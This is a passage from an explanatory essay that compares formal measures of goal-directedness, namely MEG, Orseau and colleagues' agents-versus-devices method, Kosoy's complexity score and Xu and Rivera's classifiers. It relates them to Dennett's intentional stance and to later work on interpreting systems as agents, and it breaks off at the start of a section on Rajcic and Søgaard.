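MacDermott and colleagues tested MEG in CliffWorld, a simulated 4-by-10 grid. An agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right corner, with a cliff along the top row between them. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent one square further up than its move would take it. The agent receives 10 points in the goal square, −10 in a cliff square and −1 anywhere else.

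Each policy got two scores. The "known" score uses the points above as the utility function. The "best-fitting" score uses a small neural network trained to find the utility function over the squares that best predicted the policy.

In one experiment, the agent took a random move with some probability at each step and the best move otherwise, which made it less reliable.

| Probability of a random move | Known utility function | Best-fitting utility function |
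|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 |

Both scores fall almost to zero as the moves become more random, as they should. But the known score is surprisingly low even when only one move in ten is random. An agent that never moved at random scored 37.8 in the other experiment, so this small amount of randomness removed about 94% of the score. If the agent has four moves to choose from, a forecaster who knew exactly how it behaved would lose only about a quarter of its score.

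The likely reason is the kind of mistake the agent made. A forecast based on a utility function assigns lower probability to disastrous mistakes than to harmless ones, but this agent was as likely to step off the cliff by accident as to make any other wrong move. To allow for the falls, the forecaster has to lower β, which makes the forecast vaguer everywhere, including on squares where the agent nearly always moves sensibly. The neural network could reduce this problem by assigning different utilities to the cliff squares. Someone who knows precisely what a system is trying to do can therefore still predict it badly if he is wrong about the kind of mistakes it makes.

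In the other experiment, the agent always followed the best policy, but MacDermott and colleagues made its goal easier to reach by enlarging it from one square to two, three and then four, along the top row and the last column.

| Squares in the goal | Known utility function | Best-fitting utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

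With a larger goal, more policies do well, so knowing the goal rules out fewer of them. The known score falls by more than half as the goal grows from one square to three, then rises slightly at four. The best-fitting score barely changes. The agent kept heading for the nearest part of the goal, so a function that rewards only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the true function does. Similarly, if a traveller would be content with any hotel in town but always walks to the closest, we can better predict where she will go by assuming she wants the closest one.

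The first row also shows that the search can miss the best-fitting function. The network could choose almost any utility function over the squares, including one very close to the true one, so its score should have been at least about 37.8, but it averaged 34.3. According to the paper, the method may stop at a function that is good but not the best, so the best-fitting scores are only lower bounds.

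### The score of a thermostat

Suppose that at each reading, exactly one of a thermostat's two actions keeps the room comfortable. If the thermostat always takes that action, its MEG is log 2 ≈ 0.69 per decision, the maximum possible with two options.

MEG is therefore consistent with Silas Barta's point that a system with few options leaves little to predict at any one decision. But MEG's baseline is a random guess, so the thermostat gets the highest score available to it even though its goal predicts no better than the rule "heat when cold". Testing a goal against such a rule requires a different baseline, such as the hypothesis that the system is merely a device reacting to its inputs.

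The random guess is an especially weak baseline for a system that repeats itself. If the thermostat checks the temperature every minute, it makes 1,440 decisions a day and has a MEG of about 998 nats, or 1,440 bits. Yet if its thermometer distinguishes 41 temperatures, 41 bits are enough to specify its whole policy. The total is so large because the random guess doesn't take past decisions into account. It still gives "on" a probability of one half at 18 degrees, even if the thermostat has turned the heat on at that temperature a hundred times that day.

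Total scores are therefore hard to compare between systems that make different numbers of decisions. By total score, a thermostat would be about 26 times as goal-directed as the best agent in CliffWorld. Dividing each score by its upper limit would remove the effect of the number of decisions, but also the effect of the number of options. The thermostat, the mouse with two directions and the mouse with four would then all score 1.

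### How the choice of variables changes the score

MacDermott and colleagues warn that MEG depends heavily on which variables the forecaster chooses. If a system pursues a result the forecaster didn't include, its score may be misleadingly low. They also see little point in scoring a language model on the text it writes, since the text is the model's own action and the trivial utility function would fit it.

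MEG also depends on how the forecaster lists the actions. When the mouse with four directions always goes to the cheese, its MEG is 1.39, but this falls to 0.69 if the forecaster records only "towards the cheese" and "elsewhere". Weighting the options by their prior probabilities would avoid this, as it did for the traveller, but MEG's random guess treats every listed option as equally likely.

The forecaster's assumption about what the system can observe may matter even more. Suppose the mouse can smell the cheese but not see it, and it always goes where the smell seems to come from, which is the right direction 80% of the time. If the forecaster models its move as a response to where the cheese is, he gets a MEG of 0.19. If he models it as a response to what the mouse smells, he can predict every move and gets 0.69. The mouse's goal and behaviour are the same in both cases, but in the second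 he also knows what it believes.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make a related objection. They argue that earlier measures, including MEG (which Everitt helped to devise), mix up how hard a system tries with how able it is. They propose a measure that compares a system's performance with the best it could do given its abilities:

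(actual performance − random performance) / (best performance its abilities allow − random performance).

The mouse with the unreliable nose has an average utility of 0.6, and no mouse with that nose could do better, so it scores 0.6/0.6 = 1. A mouse with a perfect nose that went the wrong way one time in five would score 0.6. This difference helps show whether a system is performing as well as it can. But a forecaster who sees only where the cheese is can predict both mice equally well, and their MEG is the same.

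Rajcic and Søgaard ask how to describe the goal. The mouse may want this particular piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry, and it may want to eat now or later. In a grid with one piece of cheese, all these goals predict the same moves and have the same MEG. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that such a score measures how well a formal model fits a system and isn't an objective property of the system.

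This is not a problem for MEG as a measure of predictive gain, which always depends on the baseline and the description. But a high score gives a forecaster no reason to prefer one of these goals to another when the mouse meets a new kind of cheese. An observer who can design the situations can try to tell the goals apart, for example by offering cheese to a mouse that has just eaten. According to *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), such experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal, but only under strong assumptions, including that the agent pursues the goal optimally and that the observer can see everything relevant.

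### What it takes to compute

To calculate a system's MEG, the forecaster needs to know both how it behaves and what would have happened if it had acted differently, since the expected utility of each action depends on its outcomes. For the traveller, he would need her chances of catching the plane for every time she could leave, including those she never chooses. MacDermott and colleagues' method doesn't require a full causal model of the surroundings, but it does require running other policies there and recording the results. This is easy in a simulation but often impossible with a person or a firm.

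MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG may also be intractable to compute in settings with many variables, and that their experiments are preliminary. The experiments ran on a laptop, and CliffWorld has only 40 squares.

Other agents add to the difficulty. Rajcic and Søgaard describe two mice racing for the same cheese, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. Working out these mutual guesses takes time that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. A forecaster can avoid this by treating one mouse's habits as a fixed part of the other's surroundings, but the forecast will be less accurate if the first mouse changes its habits in response to the second.

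Finally, MEG averages only over the situations the system reaches. Two robots might follow the same rules everywhere except at the entrance to a building. One turns left into a maze, where it takes the only correct turn at each of 20 two-way junctions. The other turns right into an empty hall, where no move is better than any other. The maze adds 20 × log 2 ≈ 13.9 to the first robot's score and the hall adds nothing to the second's, even though each would have done exactly what the other did if it had turned the other way. A utility function may also predict well in the sampled situations but fail in others, for instance because the result it rewards usually occurred alongside the one the system pursued.

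## Comparing goals with a mechanical account

The measure by MacDermott and colleagues compares predictions based on an ascribed goal with random guessing. Even for a thermostat, ascribing a goal easily does better than guessing. A harder test compares goal ascription with the best mechanical account of the same behaviour.

The two accounts should also be about equally simple. A mechanical account can fit perfectly by listing everything the system did, and a utility function can fit perfectly by rewarding the system for doing those things, but neither predicts what the system will do next. A fair comparison therefore penalizes each account for its length as well as its errors.

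### Two collections of explanations

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns this comparison into a calculation. It describes a device by the output it gives for each input, and an agent by the utility function it maximises. An observer can describe the same object either way. Saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, while Newton's laws predict its path directly. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "heat when the temperature is below the setting" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

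Their third example is a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network plays well without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at go" is short. So even a system that only reacts to its inputs can be easier to describe as an agent than as a mechanism.

The observer starts with a collection of possible devices and a collection of possible agents. He gives each member a prior weight, which is the probability he assigns to it before seeing any behaviour, and uses these weights to average the predictions within each collection. Let D be the probability that the devices' average gave to what the system actually did, and A the probability from the agents' average. If he began by thinking an agent and a device equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

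P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D).

If the agents' logarithmic score is 3 bits better than the devices', an agent is 2³ = 8 times as likely as a device. This expresses the predictive gain over a mechanical baseline as a probability.

The weights limit the influence of devices tailored to the observed behaviour. In the ideal version, a device whose shortest program is L bits long has a weight of 2⁻ᴸ. A program that merely lists the behaviour is as long as the list, so its weight is tiny. If the system really is a device with an L-bit program, the weighted average of the devices' predictions never scores more than L bits worse than that program, however long the observer watches.

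To allow for mistakes, Orseau and colleagues assume that an agent takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks at random among the rest. They average over every value of ε from 0 to 1, treating all values as equally likely beforehand. If a system has taken a best action k times in t decisions, the probability that it will do so next time is then (k + 1)/(t + 2). After nine best actions in ten, that is 10/12, or 83%. The model treats disastrous mistakes as just as likely as harmless ones. This would have suited the unreliable agent in CliffWorld, but people usually take more care when a mistake would be serious.

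### A triangle among balloons

Orseau and colleagues tested the method in a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. An experimenter moved a triangle around the grid, and a program compared the two explanations of its path.

The agents had only four possible goals, one for each balloon. Each device's move depended on what lay directly ahead (a wall, an empty square or one of the four balloons) and on its last move. That gives 6 × 4 = 24 combinations. Each combination can lead to any of four moves, so there are 4²⁴, or about 280 trillion, possible error-free devices. Specifying one of them takes 48 bits, compared with 2 bits for a goal.

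The observer doesn't need all 48 bits, because he learns the device's rule only for the combinations that come up. The first time he sees a combination, he gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle always responds to it with the same move, the probability he gives that move rises to 2/5, then 1/2, then 4/7.

The table shows the logarithmic scores, using natural logarithms. Scores closer to 0 are better.

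| What the triangle did | Devices | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | −18.0 | −37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | −20.1 | −45.6 |
| Went straight to a balloon | −18.2 | −11.3 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | −83.5 | −72.0 |
| Changed its destination on the way | −64.5 | −30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | −141.6 | −144.1 |

Orseau and colleagues' method classified running in circles and turning at walls as the behaviour of devices. The agent models predicted the circling even worse than a random guess, which scores 25 × log (1/4) = −34.7. The researchers remark that someone might say the wall-follower "wants to avoid walls", but that the rule of turning right at a wall makes this explanation unnecessary. However, their experiment didn't test that goal, because the agent models could only have balloons as goals.

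The direct trip to a balloon makes an agent about 940 times as likely as a device. The roundabout trip makes it about 98,000 times as likely, although the triangle took nearly twice as many steps as it needed. The balloon was hard to reach, and the longer trip had more steps at which treating the triangle as an agent could predict its movement better than treating it as a device. A high probability of being an agent therefore doesn't mean that a system pursues its goal efficiently.

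People often change their minds while pursuing a goal. In one test, the triangle headed for one balloon, turned away before reaching it and went to another. If an agent must keep the same goal throughout, much of this path looks like a mistake. The agents then score −92.1, which makes a device about a trillion times as likely as an agent. Orseau and colleagues next allowed the goal to change at step t with probability 1/(t + 1). This raised the agents' score to −30.3, which makes an agent about 700 trillion times as likely as a device. If the goal never changes, this allowance lowers the score by at most log (t + 1), or 4.6 over 100 steps. The method works only because changes are improbable, since an observer who could assume a new goal at every step without a penalty could explain any path.

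Given the random path, the method assigns 92% probability to the device explanation and 8% to the goal explanation, but both collections predicted the path worse than a random guess, which scores −138.6. The method assumes that one of the two explanations is right, so a forecaster should include the random guess as a third option.

The agents also had an advantage because the program worked out their best moves from a complete map and the triangle's position, while the devices used only the square ahead and the previous move. A mechanical rule that also used the map, such as "turn left at the end of this corridor", might have predicted some of the trips equally well. The result "agent" therefore means that assuming the triangle wants a balloon gives better predictions than these particular devices do.

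### What a utility function costs to write down

Vanessa Kosoy's approach subtracts the cost of the goal directly. Suppose a forecaster is considering a utility function U. Let P be the probability that a random policy would achieve at least as much expected utility as the system's own policy. Let K(U) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes U, which is known as its Kolmogorov complexity. The goal is worth ascribing only if

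log₂ (1/P) − K(U)

is greater than 0. The first term is Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation, applied to policies instead of outcomes.

A thermostat with two readings, cold and warm, and two actions has four possible policies. Only one keeps the room comfortable at both readings, so P is 1/4 and the goal can save at most 2 bits. A single letter of ordinary computer text takes 8 bits, so writing down any utility function this way takes more bits than it saves.

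A player who has 30 legal moves in each of 20 positions has 30²⁰ possible policies. If no other policy does as well as hers, the goal saves 20 × log₂ 30 ≈ 98 bits. If three moves in each position are equally good, and she always plays one of them, it saves 66 bits.

Even a saving of 98 bits may not justify saying that she wants to win. If the forecaster's programming language has no command for the game, the description of the utility function has to include the rules. If that takes 2,000 bits, she would have to find the single best move in 408 positions, or about ten games of 40 moves each, before the goal saved more bits than its description used.

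The result also depends on how the forecaster draws random policies. If every policy is equally likely, ascribing a goal to a trader who buys every day for 250 days can save 250 bits. A short enough utility function could then pass the test, even though the rule "always buy" is also short.

Kosoy avoids this problem in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), her overview of a research programme on the mathematics of intelligent agents. Instead of asking how rarely a random policy does as well, she asks how long a program has to be to do as well. For a system with policy π, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, write her score as

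g(π) = max over U, M of [ min K(π′) − K(U, M) ],

where M fixes the system's prior beliefs, and the minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π under those beliefs.

With this definition, the thermostat scores close to 0 for the goal "keep the room close to 20", because "heat below 20" is about equally long. The trivial utility function, which rewards a system for following its own program, also scores close to 0, because its description has to contain the program.

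Kosoy's score for a system cannot exceed the length of the system's shortest program. Suppose a machine has four internal states, two possible observations and two actions. A table of its behaviour needs eight entries, each giving the next state (2 bits) and the action (1 bit), for a total of 24 bits. The machine's score therefore cannot exceed 24 bits plus a fixed amount for instructions on reading the table. The score is low for any machine with few states, whatever goal the forecaster tries.

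### Short programs that plan

Kosoy's definition has trouble with systems that pursue their goals by explicit planning. A short program can take any utility function, try every plan and carry out the best one. If that program is 1,000 bits long, a mechanical account of the whole system is at most about 1,000 bits longer than its utility function, so that function can't give the system a score above about 1,000 bits. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader objected that some highly goal-directed programs would therefore get low scores. Kosoy agreed that this was important and said she expected this version to be only a toy model. A realistic one would have to count computing time.

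Orseau and colleagues noticed the same problem in their own method. If the devices include every possible program, some of them are interpreters that can run any agent. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of the interpreter to the description, which limits how much better agents can score than devices.

Counting running time helps because such short planners can be impossibly slow. A program that searched every possible continuation of a game of go could be short, but it would take far too long to make its first move. A program that moves within a second needs stored knowledge. If it stores this in a million numbers of 16 bits each, its description takes 16 million bits, while the rules of go stay just as short. Kosoy had earlier proposed adding the logarithm of the running time to a program's length. Trying all 2ⁿ possibilities then adds about n bits to the total.

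Orseau and colleagues consider a similar penalty, the speed prior, but it creates the opposite problem in their method. The method doesn't penalise agents for the computing time their planning takes, so if it penalises devices for computing time, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating by penalising utility functions more heavily, for example by counting the length of each one twice. A different penalty could change whether a system is classified as an agent or a device in a close case.

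A forecaster has a more practical reason to count planning time on both sides of the comparison. Like the beginner watching a chess master, he can't use a player's goal to predict moves until he has worked out which moves serve it.

### Comparing ways to produce a policy

Xu and Rivera wanted a method that would work for larger systems. They compare three ways in which someone could produce a policy:

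- choose a random action for every state;
- give every state or transition a random reward, then find a policy that is best for those rewards;
- do the same, but put rewards on only a few states or transitions.

One way to measure a policy's goal-directedness is to divide the probability of getting that policy by one method, such as from random rewards, by the probability of getting it by another, such as from random actions. This approach treats a goal as simpler if it has rewards in only a few places.

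Calculating those probabilities directly would require considering every possible reward function. Xu and Rivera instead produce equal numbers of policies by each method and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives probability p that a policy came from rewards, the policy's goal-directedness is p/(1 − p). A probability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 9, or a gain of 3.2 bits.

They use random actions as a rough substitute for the devices, and they acknowledge that Orseau and colleagues' definition seems more elegant. The substitution makes the baseline much weaker, because picking an action at random in each of 250 situations would almost never match an obvious mechanical rule like "always buy".

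The first test used 10,000 small artificial environments, each with ten states and four actions, in which a system could always stay where it was. The most useful clue was whether the policy got stuck in one state. Policies that got stuck were more likely to be random, and those that reached states with many exits were more likely to come from rewards. A small neural network was no better than a simple statistical model at telling the two kinds apart.

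In less structured environments, Xu and Rivera drew 10,000 random reward functions and found the best policy for each. Even the most common policy turned up only one to three times. The policies were spread almost as evenly as randomly chosen policies, so knowing that a system is maximising some unknown reward of this kind would hardly help anyone predict its behaviour.

They also tested a simulated taxi that picks up and delivers a passenger. Their classifiers could tell whether a policy had come from rewards in many places or in only a few, but the results for other kinds of policy were inconclusive. In one test, they took policies trained to do the taxi's ordinary job and found the states where each policy stayed put. In about half of these, they replaced the action with one that moved somewhere else. The classifiers rated the altered policies as more likely than the originals to have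 come from rewards. Random changes should not make a policy better suited to a goal, so the classifiers had probably learned to detect movement.

The last test used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, a language model released by Meta. Xu and Rivera trained copies of it on maths problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) of the text, others from only ten random tokens, and others from only one. A classifier that examined the models' internal activity could distinguish these groups, even after the copies had trained on a different set of maths problems, and it correctly ranked the ten-token group between the other two. This shows that the amount of feedback in training leaves a detectable trace, but not that ascribing a goal to the model predicts what it will write.

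### When the priors decide the answer

The observer's prior probabilities can change the result when there is little evidence. Orseau and colleagues began with equal probabilities for agents and devices. Someone who thought beforehand that only one triangle in 1,000 was an agent would put the probability that this one was an agent at 49% after the direct trip to the balloon, and 99% after the roundabout one. The list of possible goals matters too. With 400 equally likely destinations instead of four, each would have a hundredth of the weight, and the odds in favour of an agent after the direct trip could fall from 940 to 1 to about 9 to 1.

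The programming language also affects the result, because it determines how long each description is. In a language with a one-bit command for "comfortable room", the two-reading thermostat would pass Kosoy's test, since the goal saves 2 bits and takes only 1 bit to describe. Kosoy replies that changing the language changes her 2023 score by at most a constant, roughly the length of a program that translates between the two languages. But that constant can outweigh a small score. A 1,000-bit translator could reverse the result for the player with a score of 98 bits, though it would barely affect a score of 16 million.

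No general method can calculate the exact length of the shortest program. A forecaster can use the shortest description he has found as an upper limit, but he may later find a shorter one for either account. A commenter on *PreDCA*, an essay about Kosoy's proposal for an AI that would infer what people value, objected that the method prefers the shorter of two utility functions that fit someone's behaviour equally well, even if the longer one describes what she wants. The forecaster won't notice the error until she faces a choice where the two functions predict different actions.

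According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Armstrong and Mindermann used arguments like the one for the trivial utility function to conclude that ascribing utility functions from behaviour alone is essentially impossible. Kosoy disagrees, because her measure rejects that function. She accepts that there is no natural way to give a rock a utility function, but she expects the best-fitting function to be nearly unique for a highly goal-directed system. Her first precise statement of this was wrong. A reader pointed out that changing the utility of whatever follows an action the system never takes may leave the same policy best. Kosoy agreed and suggested repairs. A forecaster can ignore such differences as long as the system never takes that action.

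A long mechanical account may also save more bits overall than a goal once there is enough behaviour to predict. In the example of the player with three equally good moves in each position, the goal of winning takes 2,000 bits to describe and saves 3.32 bits per position. A 10,000-bit program that predicted exactly which move she would choose would save 4.91 bits per position.

| Positions | Net saving from the goal | Net saving from the program |
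|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,322 bits | −5,093 bits |
| 5,047 | 14,766 bits | 14,765 bits |
| 10,000 | 31,219 bits | 39,069 bits |

After about 5,000 positions, the program is the better account. Another reader of the *PreDCA* essay applied the same reasoning to a person. If all policies are equally likely beforehand, and she makes more choices than it takes bits to describe her brain, the method may assign her only the goal of acting exactly as her brain makes her act. Kosoy's 2023 definition doesn't favor that answer, because such a goal takes as many bits to describe as the brain does.

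A forecaster who has the program and can run it quickly should use it. But he may never see 5,000 positions, or may be unable to work out the program from them. He can also combine the two kinds of account. If the player always chooses the winning move that uses her queen, and this habit takes 50 bits to describe, the goal and the habit together predict every move in 2,050 bits. This combined account is better than the goal alone after 32 positions, and it is always 7,950 bits shorter than the program.

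## Whether the gain depends on who is predicting

Anyone who can run a chess player's exact program should predict her moves that way instead of reasoning from her wish to win. A being that knew the laws of physics and the position of every particle could predict people in the same way, without ever needing to ascribe a goal to anything. The predictive gain from ascribing goals may therefore seem to reflect only the limits of what the rest of us know.

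### The Martians

The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an objection that Dennett answers in *True Believers*. In it, Martians land on Earth and find people as simple as engineers find thermostats. They follow the particles on Wall Street so well that they know days ahead which ink marks will appear on the tape reporting the closing Dow Jones average, yet they never think of anyone as wanting to buy or sell. According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, the objection comes from Dennett's treatment of the lectern. He disqualified it as a believer because people can predict it just as well from its physics, but the Martians can do the same with people.

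Dennett replies that the Martians would miss something objective. The stockbroker could have ordered his shares with countless other movements of his fingers and voice, and the effect on the market would have been the same. Dennett compares this to an engine, which would still run if any of many different devices replaced the spark plug. Someone who doesn't know this hasn't understood the engine, however well they predict its behavior.

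He then imagines a contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She repeats that her caller is coming home within the hour with his boss, and asks him to pick up some wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop in the drive within the hour and that two people will get out, one carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but he has to calculate every event on the way, including the braking that prevents a collision five miles away, so the Earthling's success looks like magic to him.

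We can score this contest in bits, using the logarithm of the probability each predictor gave to what happened. Suppose the Earthling gives the car's arrival a probability of 0.9, the Martian gives it 1, and the car arrives. The Martian would have lost 0.15 bits by using the Earthling's method. But suppose the Martian knows everything except the state of the driver's brain. If the driver passes ten junctions with two exits each, there are 1,024 possible routes, and perhaps 16 of them get him home in time. A Martian who can't tell which way the driver will turn gives his arrival a probability of 1/64, and would gain 5.85 bits by ascribing to the driver the goal of getting home.

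The story therefore shows how much a physicist has to know before he can predict without ascribing goals. It can't show that goals improve a perfect forecast, because nothing can. The Martian also lacks understanding, but he could gain even that by repeating his calculation with the broker using his other hand, or a different telephone, and finding that the market reacts the same way each time. After enough of these trials, he would have discovered Dennett's pattern by brute force.

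Dennett points out a flaw in his own story. A Martian who competes with an Earthling already treats the Earthling as having beliefs and a desire to win. Dennett concludes that any creature that observes, predicts and communicates must see at least itself this way. That may be true, but it shows only that the Martian has the idea of a goal, not that the idea makes the Martian's forecasts more accurate.

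### Patterns as shorter descriptions

In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) describes more exactly what the Martians miss. He prints 900 dots in ten rows of ninety, alternating ten black dots with ten white ones, and then adds random errors. Listing the colour of every dot takes 900 bits. He proposes that a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than such a list, whether or not anyone can find that description.

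Suppose 1% of the dots have the wrong colour. An efficient code can record where the errors are in about 73 bits, and describing the stripes takes another 50, so the total is far below 900. If a quarter of the dots are wrong, the errors take about 730 bits, and the total of about 780 is still below 900. If half are wrong, the errors take all 900 bits and there is no pattern left. The result also depends on the code. The obvious method is to list the position of each wrong dot, which takes about ten bits per dot, or 2,250 bits when a quarter of the dots are wrong. Someone who tried only that method would wrongly conclude that there was no pattern.

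This definition links directly to prediction. A forecaster who correctly expects each dot to match the stripes with probability 0.75 scores an average of −0.81 bits per dot, while a random guess scores −1. Over 900 dots the forecaster gains 170 bits, which is exactly what the efficient code saves before we count the bits needed to describe the stripes. A real pattern in Dennett's sense therefore guarantees a gain over random guessing, but not over predicting from the physics that produced the dots.

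Whether anyone notices a pattern depends on the viewer. If someone rewrites the dots as a string of digits, each standing for four dots, human readers can no longer see the stripes. Expert chess players can remember a whole position from a real game after a glance, but they do much worse when the pieces are placed at random. In Dennett's view, the patterns exist whether or not anyone notices them, and people differ in their ability to use them.

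People may also sensibly use different patterns in the same data. Dennett imagines Jones, who uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, and Brown, who has found some order in those errors and is wrong only 5% of the time. If Jones is wrong 30% of the time, he gains 0.12 bits per forecast and Brown gains 0.71. But if Brown's calculations take ten times as long, Jones gains 1.19 bits in the time Brown needs for one forecast. Both patterns are real, and who gains more information in a given time depends on how quickly each man can calculate.

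The mathematician John Conway's Game of Life shows the same trade-off in a world whose physics is completely known. It runs on a grid of cells that are either on or off. At each step, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who applies this rule predicts the grid perfectly. But the grid can hold a working computer that plays chess against itself.

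Dennett estimates that computing White's next move from the rule would mean following a few trillion cells through a few hundred thousand steps. That is around 10¹⁸ updates, or about 30 years' work for a machine that does a billion a second. An observer who has worked out which groups of cells stand for which chess moves can find White's likely move in his head, by ascribing a goal to White. He may be wrong, since the program may play badly or stray cells may break the computer. But if he has to bet on the move within the hour, he can't use the rule in time, so his only alternative to ascribing a goal is to guess.

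McCarthy took a compatible view in *Comments on Dennett's True Believers* (1979). He wrote that belief and similar concepts have meaning only within approximate theories, and that people wrongly reject them because they don't give an answer in every conceivable state of the world. The Martians are such a case, since no actual forecaster knows what they know.

The gain also doesn't settle whether goals and beliefs exist. Dennett notes that Jerry Fodor, who thinks beliefs are structures in the brain, and Paul Churchland, who denies that beliefs exist, agree that ascribing beliefs to people reliably predicts what they do. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we accept Dennett's criterion, the fact that ascribing agency to an AI system is useful, and perhaps indispensable for explanation, is at least good evidence that the system is an intentional agent. Anyone who uses this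 argument has to say for whom the ascription is useful.

### Bennett's objection to "stance"

Bennett counted himself an ally of Dennett's but wanted him to drop the word "stance", which suggests that people may treat a thing as having goals whenever they like. Since Bennett granted that chemistry explains an animal's movements more deeply, he asked why anyone should explain them by what the animal wants. People might answer that they have to because they don't know the chemistry, or that they need no justification for looking at an animal however they choose. Bennett found traces of both replies in Dennett. The first reply fails for the Martians, who do know the chemistry, and the second would also allow people to ascribe goals to a thermostat.

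Bennett's own answer is the unity condition, that a goal must bring together episodes that no single mechanism unites. With conditions like this, he argued, we can say which facts about an animal's behaviour justify an ascription, and we no longer need to speak of adopting a stance. He acknowledged that Dennett also thinks there is a fact about whether behaviour shows the right patterns, but thought the word "stance" makes Dennett seem "less of a realist and more of a libertine" than he is.

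Dennett and Bennett disagreed over a vending machine that accepts both American quarters and Panamanian quarter-balboas. Dennett held that in the United States the machine takes a balboa for a quarter by mistake, and that after years of use in Panama it makes the opposite mistake, because its new owners want something different from it. Bennett replied that the machine is too simple for the idea of a mistake to apply, and that it can't have the goal of collecting coins because it does nothing to bring them in. Their dispute doesn't affect the prediction, since on either account the machine will hand over a drink for either coin.

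Bennett's test depends on the animal, not the observer, but the predictive gain depends on both. A Martian could agree that the animal passes the test and still predict every step of its chase after a rabbit without mentioning food.

### Reading beliefs and goals into a machine

Researchers on as-if agency, who leave open whether a system really is an agent, have also looked inside systems. In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) assume that the observer, like the Martian, already knows how the system works physically. They ask whether he can consistently interpret the system's physical states as beliefs and its outputs as the best actions for some goal given those beliefs, but they don't ask whether ascribing goals would improve his predictions.

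The method for beliefs comes from Virgo, Biehl and McGregor's *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). The observer chooses an interpretation map, which assigns to each physical state a set of probabilities about something hidden from the system. The map has to be consistent over time. When an input i changes the system's state, the new state must correspond to the belief that Bayes' rule gives. If the hidden thing h doesn't change, that is

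new b(h) = P(i | h) × b(h) / Σ P(i | h′) × b(h′),

where b is the old belief and the sum runs over every possibility h′.

A box has a counter that starts at 0. A red signal adds 1 and a blue signal subtracts 1. The box lights a red lamp when the count is above 0 and a blue lamp otherwise.

An observer might say that the box is trying to identify whether a jar of beads is two-thirds red or two-thirds blue, and that each signal reports the colour of a bead drawn from the jar and put back. He reads a count of n as the belief that the odds of a mostly red jar are 2ⁿ to 1. A red bead is twice as likely to be drawn from a mostly red jar as from a mostly blue one, so by Bayes' rule it should double the odds, which adding 1 to the count does. If the goal is to light the lamp that matches the jar, red is the better choice whenever the odds are above even, meaning the count is above 0. The interpretation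 is therefore consistent, and the box acts perfectly on the beliefs and goal ascribed to it.

Other interpretations work equally well. If four-fifths of the beads have the main colour, a count of n means odds of 4ⁿ to 1. Under this interpretation, a count of 2 means the box is 94% sure that the jar is mostly red, compared with 80% under the first. The hidden thing could also be tomorrow's weather, with the red lamp as advice to take an umbrella. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) states that the choice of an interpretation map belongs to the observer, not to the system.

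That choice has limits. Suppose the observer says that lighting red by mistake is three times as bad for the box as lighting blue by mistake. The box should then light red only when the odds are above 3 to 1. In fact it lights red at a count of 1, where the odds with the two-thirds jars are only 2 to 1, so he has to give up this interpretation. With the four-fifths jars the odds are 4 to 1, so he can keep the unusual goal if he also changes the beliefs that go with it.

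All the consistent readings predict the same lamps as the rule about the counter, so an observer who knows that rule gains nothing from them. Someone who has never seen inside the box, but has heard that it guesses the jar from the beads, can predict the lamp after a long run of signals. That prediction would be right even if there were no jar and a child were pressing the buttons, because Biehl and Virgo require the ascribed beliefs to be consistent but not to be true.

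McGregor and colleagues look only at a system's behaviour. They imagine an environment that the system might believe it is in, and a success that it tries to achieve at least once. They prove that for any system that always responds to the same history in the same way, there is an imagined environment in which its behaviour is the only best one. Their simplest example is an environment where the first departure from that behaviour makes success impossible. The proof resembles the one for the trivial utility function, and it applies to clocks as well as people.

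In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) say their work calls into question whether anyone can distinguish agents from non-agents in principle. They contrast this with the approach of Orseau and colleagues, who start with predefined collections of agents and devices and get a verdict that depends on the prior weights. If every deterministic system is the best possible agent for some goal, then no behaviour can prove that a system isn't an agent.

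The theorem concerns which ascriptions an observer can make without contradiction, a much weaker standard than whether they help the observer predict. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework can't yet be used to determine which ascriptions are better or more natural, and they suspect the answer depends on the limits on a system's memory and computing power. They also doubt that it will ever be useful to ascribe to a real agent the belief that it must act exactly as it does.

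One of their results does bear on forecasting. Suppose a machine needs to succeed only once, and its first attempt has a 90% chance of success, but it never learns the outcome. It can then pull lever A, which works only if the first attempt succeeded, or lever B, which works only if it failed. The machine should pull B, because its choice matters only if the first attempt failed. An observer who thinks A is probably the working lever may expect it to pull A instead. To predict the machine correctly from moment to moment, the observer has to ascribe to it the beliefs it would hold if it had not yet succeeded, which differ from his own.

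### The case against an objective measure

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their argument has roughly these steps:

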